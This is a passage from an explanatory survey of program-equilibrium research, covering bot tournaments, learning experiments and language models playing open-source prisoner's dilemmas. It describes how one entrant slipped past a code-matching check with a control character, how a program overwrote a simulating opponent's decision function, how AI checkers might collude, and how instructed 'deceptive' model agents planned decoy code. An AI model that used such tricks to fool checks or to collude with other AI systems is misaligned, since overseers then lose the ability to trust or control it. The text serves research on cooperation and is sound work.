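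The bind also affected programs that were trying to reciprocate. During the discussion, one participant proposed the random stopping rule that Oesterheld later published as ε-grounded FairBot. Another urged everyone to write a "MimicBot" with a countdown. At rank 0, it cooperates. At any higher rank, it simulates how the opponent plays against the MimicBot one rank lower, and copies the result. Suppose that it meets a program that exploits CooperateBots and otherwise returns whatever its opponent does:

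1. The rank-0 MimicBot always cooperates, so the program defects against it.
2. The rank-1 MimicBot copies that defection. The program foresees this and defects too.
3. The rank-2 MimicBot copies the defection from step 2, and so on for every rank.

The two therefore defect against each other no matter how high the countdown starts, although each would cooperate with a copy of itself. A participant pointed this out after the contest, using PrudentBot as the example.

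### No known proof search

No entrant in the three contests described a program that searched for proofs. Before the 2013 deadline, someone asked whether the method was feasible within ten seconds. Another person replied that an entry would have to contain a theorem prover that could prove things about itself and about its opponent's prover, so Löbian cooperation was "not your best bet in this tournament". The same person suggested that one of the theorists could hold a separate tournament for modal agents, using the Haskell calculator.

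The entry most like PrudentBot used simulations instead of proofs. Its first version cooperated if its opponent would cooperate in return and would also defect against DefectBot. The second condition made it defect against CooperateBots, and its author removed that condition because programs that checked for such exploitation would not have cooperated with it. He later regretted the change, since the field included three CooperateBots. The program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code, and it scored 25.

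Afterwards, one participant proposed replacing the programs with sets of logical axioms. Each entrant would submit axioms about whom they cooperate with, and a standard theorem prover supplied by the organiser would deduce both moves from the two sets combined. Another participant objected that two sets might each be consistent but contradict each other when combined, in which case the result would depend on which proof the prover found first.

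### The 2014 tournament with simulation

In 2014, another LessWrong member organised an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament with 100 turns per match. Programs written in Haskell could simulate their opponents before each move. The payoffs were the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, so two programs that always cooperated scored 300 each. Eleven programs entered, and the lower-scoring ones dropped out after each round-robin. The organiser ran the whole competition 1,000 times.

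CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place overall, followed by VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot and TatForTit. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, the top three cooperated throughout the final and shared the win. TatForTit won 32 runs outright, and CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared the other five. The top three used much the same method. They simulated the rest of the match to see whether the opponent would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and defected if it wouldn't.

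Simulation was useful mainly near the end of a match. Tit-for-tat can punish a defection only on the next turn, so it can't punish one on turn 100, the last turn. A program that can simulate the last turns can retaliate in advance. CheeseBot's author described a simple version that defects for good once either player has defected. On turn 98, it simulates turns 99 and 100, and if the opponent is going to defect on either, it defects first. An opponent does best against it by cooperating on all 100 turns.

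Otherwise, simulation made little difference. A version of tit-for-tat that used no simulation had the second-highest average score in the opening stage and survived that stage every time, though it never won. Pip, which used nearly 500 lines of code to sort opponents into types through elaborate simulations, never survived the opening stage. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well as his own program. Most of the cooperation has an ordinary explanation, which is that the players met 100 times in a row and could punish each other later.

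### The Darwin Game and the clone pact

The 2020 contest used a different base game, described in *The Darwin Game* (2020) by the LessWrong member lsusr. Both programs name a whole number from 0 to 5 on each turn. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores its own number; otherwise, neither scores. Two cooperative programs will therefore alternate between 2 and 3, averaging 2.5 per turn. Each pairing lasted at least 100 turns.

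Every program began with 100 copies in a common pool. A program's share of the points in one round became its share of the pool in the next. This is a form of replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Copies of the same program automatically received the full 2.5 points each when they met. Programs could read their opponent's source code, and *The Darwin Game* encouraged entrants to coordinate with each other.

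Ten entrants agreed to submit versions of a shared program called CloneBot. It compared the common part of its text with the opponent's and, if they matched, cooperated perfectly. The clones used differences between the members' own additions to settle who would play 3 first. Until round 90, all clones were to behave alike and grow gradually more aggressive towards outsiders, after which each member's own code would take over. This is CliqueBot with a private section, much like Howard's suggestion that programs compare only the relevant subroutine.

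Eight of the ten kept to the agreement and one submitted nothing. The remaining member, Multicore, spent more than eight hours looking for a way past the text check and found one in how the check split text into lines. The check treated an obscure control character as the end of a line, but Python doesn't. Multicore replaced the ordinary line breaks after a comment with this character. The text still matched the agreed version line for line under the check, but Python treated the rest of the shared code as part of the comment and ran Multicore's own code instead.

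Multicore's program kept cooperating with the clones but also cooperated with outsiders that the clones were trying to drive out, so it collected points from both and won. All the clones had died out before round 90, and the last rival, a simple program designed to start alternating as soon as possible, died out in round 1,208. The result depended heavily on details of the set-up. In an earlier run, which lsusr discarded because of bugs in the game software, the clones had taken over more than half of the pool by round 10.

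An entrant called Measure had foreseen the danger. When invited to join the clones, Measure asked how surprised they would be if somebody got past the code check and defected from the group (quoted in the 2020 post *The Darwin Game—Rounds 1 to 2*).

Measure's program set a trap for opponents that simulated it. When run by an opponent, it searched the computer's memory for the opponent's decision function and replaced it with one that always played 0. The trap worked against at least one entry. Multicore had guarded against such attacks by simulating only very short, simple programs. The only ones that qualified were two that friends had submitted to help Multicore, who concluded that the simulation had been unnecessary. In the theorems, a simulated program can only return an action, but on a real computer the simulator has to enforce this limit.

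### Scoring that rewards harming rivals

All three contests declared a winner, which gave entrants a reason to lower their opponents' scores. Players in a prisoner's dilemma care only about their own payoff, but in a ranking they may move up a place whenever an opponent loses points. Oesterheld makes this objection in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. If a player could secretly remove 100 points from an opponent's score without changing their own, someone who cared only about their own score would have no reason to do it, but someone who wanted to win always would. They would even give up a few of their own points to do it.

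Oesterheld guesses that the problem is fairly minor in simple prisoner's dilemmas, because they offer few ways to hurt others at little loss to oneself. The earlier contests offered at least two such ways. In 2013, Quinn's nine-second delay added nothing to the program's own score in a match that would have ended in mutual defection anyway, but it could make a simulator lose a point. A participant had warned Mennen about this before the contest. Mennen agreed but expected the effect to be small with many entries.

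In the 2014 case, TatForTit defected against CheeseBot on turn 98, and both defected on the last two turns. TatForTit finished with 298 points and CheeseBot with 293, whereas cooperation throughout would have given them 300 each. TatForTit's early defection would have been a mistake in an ordinary repeated game, but in the 32 runs that TatForTit won, it eliminated CheeseBot from the competition.

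Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive, but it would also pay people merely for entering, and an entry fee might make the contest legally a form of gambling. Oesterheld's alternative is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it never plays a program it is competing with. However, each program then faces about half as many opponents, which makes the scores less reliable. The incentive would also return if outsiders reran the published programs as one big tournament and their ranking carried prestige.

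The Cooperative AI Foundation article also mentions that when only the top places count, entrants do better with risky strategies than with reliable ones. The split doesn't address this fault. The 2013 contest was of this kind, with one round per pair and one prize, which suited its three random programs.

### What a small contest can test

A program equilibrium result applies to one particular set of programs, and none of these contests tested such a set. The 2013 field mixed 21 programs, and many entrants would have changed theirs had they known what the others were submitting. The simulators' poor scores therefore don't contradict any theorem, nor does the cooperation in 2014 confirm one.

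The contests provide evidence on whether the theorists guessed correctly which programs people would write. Barasz and colleagues thought PrudentBot was good enough for the opponents it was likely to meet. The 2013 entrants submitted unconditional cooperators, programs that chose at random, programs that crashed, and at least one program that its author had deliberately misdescribed. PrudentBot would have exploited the unconditional cooperators, but it would have defected against any program whose cooperation it couldn't prove. The tournament had only 21 entries and a $50 prize, however, so it is weak evidence of what people would submit with more time and more at stake. Several participants expected the random programs to do badly in a second tournament, once everyone knew to look for them.

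An organiser could test an equilibrium more directly by publishing one program, such as ε-grounded FairBot, and paying entrants according to how many points they scored against it. By the theorem, nobody can average more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Anyone who averaged more would have found a way to break the theorem's assumptions, as Multicore did with a control character and Measure did with a trap for simulators. Such a contest would not show how players come to choose the equilibrium program. To study that, an organiser would need the same people to enter repeatedly and revise their programs after seeing the results.

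## Experiments with learned policies and partly visible opponents

Unlike the tournament entrants, a learning algorithm can revise a program thousands of times as it plays. It usually adjusts a policy, a rule for choosing actions that depends on numbers called parameters. Researchers have trained policies against each other to see whether they learn to cooperate. They have also studied how much a program needs to know about its opponent, since full source code is rarely available and a neural network can't easily take another network of its own size as input.

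### Two learners that can predict each other

In Hutter's (2020) *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, two agents repeatedly played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, adjusting their parameters after each game. Each agent received 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 40 and the cooperator received nothing. Each agent could simulate the other before acting, as ε-grounded FairBot does. To prevent an endless chain of simulations, each had to act without simulating at least 0.1% of the time.

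Four probabilities describe such an agent:

- s, the probability that it simulates its opponent
- c, the probability that it cooperates when it doesn't simulate
- a, the probability that it cooperates after simulating a cooperation
- b, the probability that it cooperates after simulating a defection

The settings s = 0.999, c = 1, a = 1 and b = 0 give ε-grounded FairBot. If x is the agent's overall probability of cooperating and y is its opponent's, then

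x = (1 − s)c + s(ay + b(1 − y)).

The opponent has an equation of the same form. Solving the two equations together gives both probabilities exactly, so the experiment did not need a chain of simulations.

The agents learned by gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes the small change in parameters that most increases the expected payoff. Hutter compared three versions. A "naive" learner treats its opponent as fixed. A LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) learner predicts how its opponent will adjust next and favours changes that steer this adjustment to raise its own payoff. SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping) does the same but limits the steering to keep the learning stable.

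Naive learners ended up defecting against each other, while LOLA learners ended up cooperating. After 1,000 adjustments, the higher-scoring agent in each pair averaged 29.19 and the other 28.74, across 100 runs. Cooperation was most reliable when each learner expected its opponent to take steps about three times their actual size. When two LOLA learners expected steps thirty times too large, their average fell to 23.89.

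This cooperation depended on transparency, meaning that the agents could simulate each other. With Hutter's payoffs, a player gains 10 by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Without transparency, neither agent could change the direction of the other's learning, and LOLA learners would end up defecting too.

The learned policies resembled ε-grounded FairBot, but the two agents in a pair usually differed. Both almost always cooperated after simulating their partner cooperating. The agent with the lower payoff often acted without simulating, and it sometimes cooperated even after simulating a defection. The agent with the higher payoff rarely acted without simulating, but it often defected when it did, and so occasionally exploited its partner.

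Hutter's explanation for the difference also shows why naive learners fail. Against an exact ε-grounded FairBot, a CooperateBot earns as much as another FairBot. If the opponent occasionally acts at random, the CooperateBot earns slightly more, because it doesn't retaliate and so doesn't provoke retaliation. A naive learner therefore drifts towards unconditional cooperation, and its opponent then has less reason to keep cooperating. Hutter tested this by starting pairs close to ε-grounded FairBot, with the first three probabilities at about 95% and the last at about 5%. Cooperation between naive learners began to decay after a few hundred adjustments, while LOLA learners kept cooperating for all 1,000.

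Two FairBots can therefore be in equilibrium and still stop cooperating once they start to learn. LOLA prevents this, but a LOLA learner has to predict how its opponent will change, which requires knowing the opponent's parameters and payoffs and assuming that it learns by gradient ascent. Hutter also chose four parameters that could express FairBot, so the agents only had to find the right values.

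Transparency was much less useful in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both swerve, they get 30 each. If only one does, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither does, they crash and lose 30 each. A LOLA learner set to predict steps three times too large averaged 33.00 against one set to predict steps of the right size, which averaged 9.80. When simplified versions of LOLA and SOS were set to predict very large steps, each learner predicted that the other would swerve, and both drove straight on.

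### Cooperation based on a single number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) replaced the opponent's source code with one number. Each player submits a policy, and before acting, each policy receives a possibly noisy measurement of how different the two policies are. A mediator could supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base.

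In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

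If both players choose a threshold of 1, the measured difference never exceeds it, and both always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers their threshold slightly, to 1 − x:

1. The gap between the thresholds is now x, which raises both measurements by x.
2. Player 1's policy has a lower threshold and a higher measurement, so it defects with probability 2x.
3. Player 2's policy has the same threshold as before but a higher measurement, so it defects with probability x.
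4. Each defection by player 1's policy gains player 1 one point, for an average gain of 2x. Each defection by player 2's policy costs player 1 three points, for an average loss of 3x.

Player 1 loses x overall, so neither player wants to lower their threshold. Raising it doesn't help either, because that widens the gap without allowing any extra defection. But any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. If both players choose 0.5, for instance, each cooperates only half the time.

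Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these games. Any outcome that gives each player at least their threat point is an equilibrium under some measure of the difference between policies. It is enough for the measure to give 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy then plays its part in the agreed outcome if the measure gives 0 and punishes the other player if it gives 1. CliqueBot uses the same construction, except that it compares the programs itself.

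A measure designed for this purpose doesn't have to reflect similarity in any ordinary sense. It could give 0 for two quite different policies and 1 for two identical ones, which would support the same unequal bargains as Tennenholtz's theorem. A second theorem rules these out under stricter conditions. The measure must treat the players alike, and no policy may appear closer to yours than an exact copy of it. You must also be able to play any strategy while appearing as different from your opponent as possible. Both players then receive the same payoff in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. Otherwise, the player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

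The second theorem also requires a symmetric game in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The example's payoffs meet this condition, but the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

### Training networks to recognise similar opponents

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation, using a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating is itself a complicated task. One mathematical function represents cooperation and another represents defection, and how cooperative a network's output is depends on how close it is to each. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The measured difference is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on random inputs, plus noise. The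 players meet only once, so repetition can't explain any cooperation.

The networks took turns to learn, each improving its payoff against the other's current policy. In 26 runs from random starting points, they ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257. Cooperating only with similar opponents raises a network's payoff when the opponent already does the same. Otherwise, defection is the best reply, so neither network gains by adopting this policy first.

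The researchers therefore pretrained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against a randomly generated network, a method they call CCDR ("Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random"). In all 28 runs with pretraining, the networks learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. The networks then trained against each other as before, and in 26 of the 28 runs they settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77. The two players' payoffs typically differed by only 0.04, as the second theorem would suggest.

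Some of the successful runs barely improved on mutual defection, with the lowest payoff among them at −4.854. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but quickly lost some of that cooperation once they began training against each other. Selfish training therefore preserved part of the existing cooperation but didn't discover any. Both networks also had the same special pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how either would treat a network that someone else had trained. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that practice against random networks will often leave a policy unprepared for a capable opponent that doesn't cooperate.

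### How strongly the players must affect each other

Gradient ascent can lead to cooperation without LOLA or pretraining if each player's parameters directly affect what the other player does. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculated how strong this effect has to be. In their basic model, each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5 and then cooperates with probability

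pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at 0. The constant γ is the coupling. If it is 0, each player's behaviour depends only on their own number.

Suppose that both numbers start at 0, so each player cooperates half the time. Player 1 considers raising θ₁ by a small amount h. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the effects are:

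1. Player 1's probability of cooperating rises by h/4, because the curve has a slope of one quarter at 0. Player 2's rises by γh/4.
2. Cooperating costs player 1 two points against a cooperator and one against a defector, or 1.5 on average. The first change therefore costs 1.5 × h/4.
3. Player 2's cooperation is worth three points to player 1 if player 1 cooperates and four if player 1 defects, or 3.5 on average. The second change therefore gains 3.5 × γh/4.

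Raising the number pays if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, which means that γ must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. For payoffs T for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the victim, the threshold is

γ\* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

Todorov and colleagues checked the formula by running gradient ascent at 100 values of γ in each of four games, with 20 random starts per value. In each game, average cooperation crossed one half near the predicted threshold. A harsher prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 3, 2 and 0, needed a coupling of 5/7.

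The threshold applies only near the starting point. If both players cooperate with probability p, raising the number further benefits a player only if γ exceeds (1 + p)/(4 − p). This bound rises from 1/4 when both almost always defect to 2/3 when both almost always cooperate. If γ is 0.5, two players who keep their numbers equal would stop raising them when p reaches 2/3.

A coupling can lead the players to full cooperation without making full cooperation an equilibrium. At γ = 0.7, when both players have reached 5, the most cooperative number, either could raise its payoff from 3 to about 3.96 by jumping to about −4.7. Gradient ascent moves only in small steps, so it never makes that jump. At γ = 1.5, the jump doesn't raise the payoff, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

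It holds, however, because the model doesn't let players choose to defect. At γ = 1.5, a player whose opponent has chosen 5 still cooperates about 92% of the time after choosing −5. In the program games described earlier, a player can always submit DefectBot. Here both players must use a response rule they can't change. This also explains why gradient ascent succeeds where Hutter's naive learners failed, since those learners could learn to stop responding to each other.

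Todorov and colleagues let the players learn the response rule as well, using a small neural network. Learners that began with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs, but those that began with no dependence on either player's number didn't reliably learn to cooperate. Like the pretrained networks, the learners needed a designer to choose a suitable starting point.

### Selection among eight programs

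Duclaux and colleagues calculated which programs would spread in a population, without using learning. They used their machine-checked theorems to determine the payoffs for every pair of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player lost 1.

If players may choose among the programs at random, this game has infinitely many equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 corner points, which fall into three groups. In one, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they always defect and get nothing. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player randomises among CooperateBot and two other programs, OBot and EBot. They both cooperate with probability 11/18 and average 1.5 each.

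In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The extreme case shows why. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability 6/9, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DupocBot with probability 1/9. In this library, TitForTatBot treats each opponent as that opponent treats CooperateBot. Two programs might exploit this mixture:

- DefectBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, which averages 2.
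- OBot cooperates with CooperateBot for 2, exploits TitForTatBot for 3 and gets nothing from DupocBot. This also averages 2.

Neither gets more than 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If the player chose DupocBot any less often, at least one of them would get more than 2. So a small share of DupocBot can protect a much larger share of unconditional cooperators.

The researchers simulated replicator dynamics from random starting mixtures to see which equilibrium a population would reach. With the eight-program library, every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was sometimes the only survivor, but it usually shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. The outcomes of two pairings in this library depend on the unresolved questions about proof length. If those turned out the other way, 95.9% of populations would reach full cooperation. In a larger library of ten programs,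 97.5% did.

The simulations leave out random changes in the population, which could undermine this cooperation. Once only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot remain, all three earn 2 and their shares stop changing. In a real population, DupocBot's share might slowly drift downwards, and a newly written defector could then invade. The choice of eight programs also matters, since selection can only favour programs in the library.

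### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program less information about its opponent. Instead of the opponent's code, a program receives a belief, which is a probability for each of the eight programs that the opponent might be. It cooperates if the programs with which it would cooperate under full transparency have a high enough total probability. The researchers call the required probability the program's caution, so a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if that total is at least 80%.

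Their transparency scale measures the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0, where it reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. In one set of simulations, programs were easy to confuse if they behaved alike against most opponents, and in another if their source code was similar. The researchers tested 101 levels of transparency at nine levels of caution.

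Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when programs were confused by behaviour and 0.07 when they were confused by code. At a caution of 1, only full transparency produced full cooperation. Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

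The figure of 0.48 applies only to this model, not to real systems. Some abrupt change was to be expected, because there are only eight programs and each switches from defection to cooperation as soon as its belief reaches a fixed level. The finding that more cautious programs need better information is more likely to hold in other settings. Duclaux and colleagues study the effect mainly because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might use such information to collude.

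### Deviations that the opponent can't detect

More information about an opponent's program doesn't help if players can still deviate without being detected. Duclaux and colleagues say that you have "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program you submit and whatever signal it receives, you could replace it with one that looks the same to your opponent and takes any action you like. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

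The proof is short:

1. Take any equilibrium of the program game, and suppose that player 2's program ends up playing some action.
2. Player 1 can submit a lookalike program that plays the best reply to that action.
3. Player 2's program receives the same signal as before, so it plays the same action as before.
4. Player 1 would gain from this switch unless the original program was already playing a best reply. Since the programs are in equilibrium, it must have been.
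5. The same argument applies to player 2. Each action is therefore a best reply to the other, which makes the pair an equilibrium of the base game.

The company that publishes CliqueBot and runs DefectBot deviates in this way. Testing has the same weakness unless, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, the program can't distinguish the tests from the real game. The signal in Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment partly avoids the problem because it compares what the two networks actually do. A network can't become much less cooperative across the tested inputs without changing the measurement.

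The theorem also suggests caution about the threshold of 0.48. The eight available programs may not include a defector that looks enough like DupocBot, but players who could write any program would have a strong incentive to write one.

### Language models that are told how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models that had no special training for the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that it was playing a one-shot game against another model, and that the two were similar to a stated degree, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers for each condition.

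When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given similarity scores, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff. Many treated the score as the probability that the other model would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turned this idea into an equilibrium concept in which, if one player switches to another action, the opponent makes the same switch with probability b. With the usual payoffs, a player who switches from cooperation to defection then gets 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise. The average is 5 − 4b, which is less than the 3 from mutual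 cooperation when b is above one half. The argument is a graded version of Rapoport's and faces the same objection, that one player's choice may not influence the other's. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason that the other player decides separately, and it defected even when the score was 100%.

The source of the score made little difference to most of the models. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it was based on a particular set of questions, such as moral dilemmas, or on coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified a score based on random events as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Three of the original nine models also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

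The researchers then calculated similarity scores from the models' actual answers. With scores based on personality or moral questions, the models achieved about 72% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their answers differed so much that they defected almost every time. But when the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high ratings even on that exam, and achieved about 62% of the possible gain.

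In this experiment, the score is fixed before the game starts, so a model can defect without changing it. In Oesterheld and colleagues' games, by contrast, a player who submits a less cooperative policy also changes the number that the opponent receives. An operator facing the six responsive models could train a model to answer the benchmark questions the way those models do and then defect in the game. The score would stay high, and the six models would keep cooperating.

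## Experiments with language models that write and read strategies

Language models can both write and read programs, so researchers no longer have to design the players in an open-source game by hand. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated populations of agents that used them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also gave each program its opponent's source code. They describe their work, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, as the first study of language models in open-source games.

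### Predicting cooperation from source code

A model has to work out what an opponent's program will do before it can respond sensibly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability with the SPARC benchmark (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation). It contains 239 strategies from Axelrod, a Python library for research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the correct answer.

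A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following the code, so the researchers made two altered versions of each program. The masked version has no comments and replaces the strategy's name with an uninformative label. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with meaningless strings.

The researchers tested twelve models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for six of them. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are designed to reason before answering, and the researchers asked the other four to reason step by step.

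| | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **Kimi K2** | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference. Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right without it and 79.7% with it. Removing the names had much less effect, which suggests that the better models were following the logic of the code. They may still have recognised some strategies by their structure, since the training data probably included published work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All the models were less accurate at predicting programs with random choices.

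It's hard to tell from these scores how far the models improved on guessing, because the results include no score for always giving the more common answer. SPARC also doesn't test whether a model can tell tit-for-tat from CooperateBot, though a careful player would want to know the difference. Both cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, so the correct answer is "yes" for both. PrudentBot makes this kind of distinction by checking how its opponent treats DefectBot.

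The best model, o4-mini, also misjudged one program in eight. A player that relied on its predictions would therefore lack FairBot's protection against exploitation, and an opponent could look for programs that the model misjudges.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents play repeated open-source games. Both agents ran on Kimi-K2, a 2025 model. Each game had ten "meta-rounds", which went as follows:

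1. Each agent sees the program its opponent used in the previous meta-round and the history of the earlier ones.
2. It describes a strategy in ordinary language, then turns the description into a Python function. The opponent never sees the description.
3. The two functions play the base game. Each receives the opponent's current source code, its own source code and the moves played so far.
4. The agents see the scores and can rewrite their programs for the next meta-round.

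One base game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one red coin and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

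The researchers gave the agents one of three objectives. Payoff-maximizing agents had only to maximize their score. Cooperative agents also had to maximize their score, but as cooperatively as possible and without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever this helped them, for example in how they presented their code. Each of the six possible pairings played ten times.

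All three types of agent generally scored highest against cooperative agents. Payoff-maximizing and deceptive agents exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents in either game, despite their instructions.

The researchers had GPT-4o classify each program by how it responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more than other agents did, and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the private descriptions, so it may have counted some deceptions that an opponent reading only the code would not have encountered.

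### Why the programs stopped reading each other

In the finding closest to the theory, programs in both base games used their opponent's source code most in the first meta-round, after which use dropped sharply. The researchers measured this by tracing the text of that code through each program's variables, function calls and conditions. A program scored high if the text affected much of what it did, and low if it relied on the history of play or on independent rules.

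In the first meta-round, an agent has no earlier program to study, so the function it writes can learn about the opponent only by reading its code or watching its moves. From the second meta-round onwards, the model can read the opponent's previous program and write a new one in response. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of these later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program, so the model, rather than the programs it wrote, did much of the code-reading.

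Responding to an opponent's previous program doesn't provide the protection that program equilibrium requires. CliqueBot checks the program it is about to play, so it detects a change before either player moves. A model that has read only the opponent's previous program can't detect a change until the change has already hurt it. It can then retaliate in the next meta-round, as players do to sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated game.

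In the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game, for example, one of the deceptive agents identified a simple rule that its opponent always followed when choosing which coin to pursue. It wrote a program that used a copy of this rule to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, then chose the move with the best immediate result. The program received the opponent's current code but never used it, so the prediction would have failed if the opponent had adopted a different rule.

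The agent had also planned to hide this look-ahead behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The program that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print contains neither, so any opponent that read it could find the look-ahead.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs had another reason to stop reading code. The base game already lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward and punish its opponent without knowing anything about its source code. Against tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs, an opponent gets:

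- 30 points for cooperating throughout
- 14 points for defecting throughout, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine
- 32 points for cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate

A program that read its opponent's code could prevent the last-round defection, but this defection gains only 2 points. Tit-for-tat needs only a few lines and deters almost all other defections. The agents quickly learned this and replaced code analysis with variants of tit-for-tat, so their programs became simpler with each meta-round.

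Tit-for-tat can't fully explain the result, because the programs also read less code in the Coin Game, where they became more complicated over most of the experiment because they had to handle the positions of players and coins. But the Coin Game also lasts many moves, so a program can respond to its opponent's behaviour without reading the opponent's source code.

The experiment shows that language models can write working programs that inspect an opponent's code before choosing an action. All the experiments together cost less than $50. In every version, the programs could see each other's code and the base game lasted more than one round, so the experiment doesn't show that reading code caused any of the cooperation.

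SPARC also measured a different skill from the one the games required. In SPARC, a language model read the code and reasoned about it. During a match, a short Python function had to analyze the opponent's code using tools for text search and parsing, and it couldn't call the model. A function that searches for the word "defect" can detect much less than the model that wrote it. It would be useful to know whether the programs would have continued to examine their opponents if they had been able to call a model during play.

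Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give the possibility of formal verification as one reason to study agents that submit programs, but they didn't use it, and no agent had to prove anything about its own program or its opponent's. Models might produce such proofs with a pipeline like the one in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which turns a description of a strategy into a machine-checked theorem. The pipeline would still have to work with ordinary Python programs, including ones an opponent had written to mislead.

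### Recognising similar code without agreeing on a text

A further experiment addressed CliqueBot's main weakness, which is that two versions of it with trivial differences defect against each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025, to write programs that cooperate if the opponent's code is similar enough to their own. In each of ten runs, two agents wrote their programs separately, without agreeing on a text, and the programs played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma.

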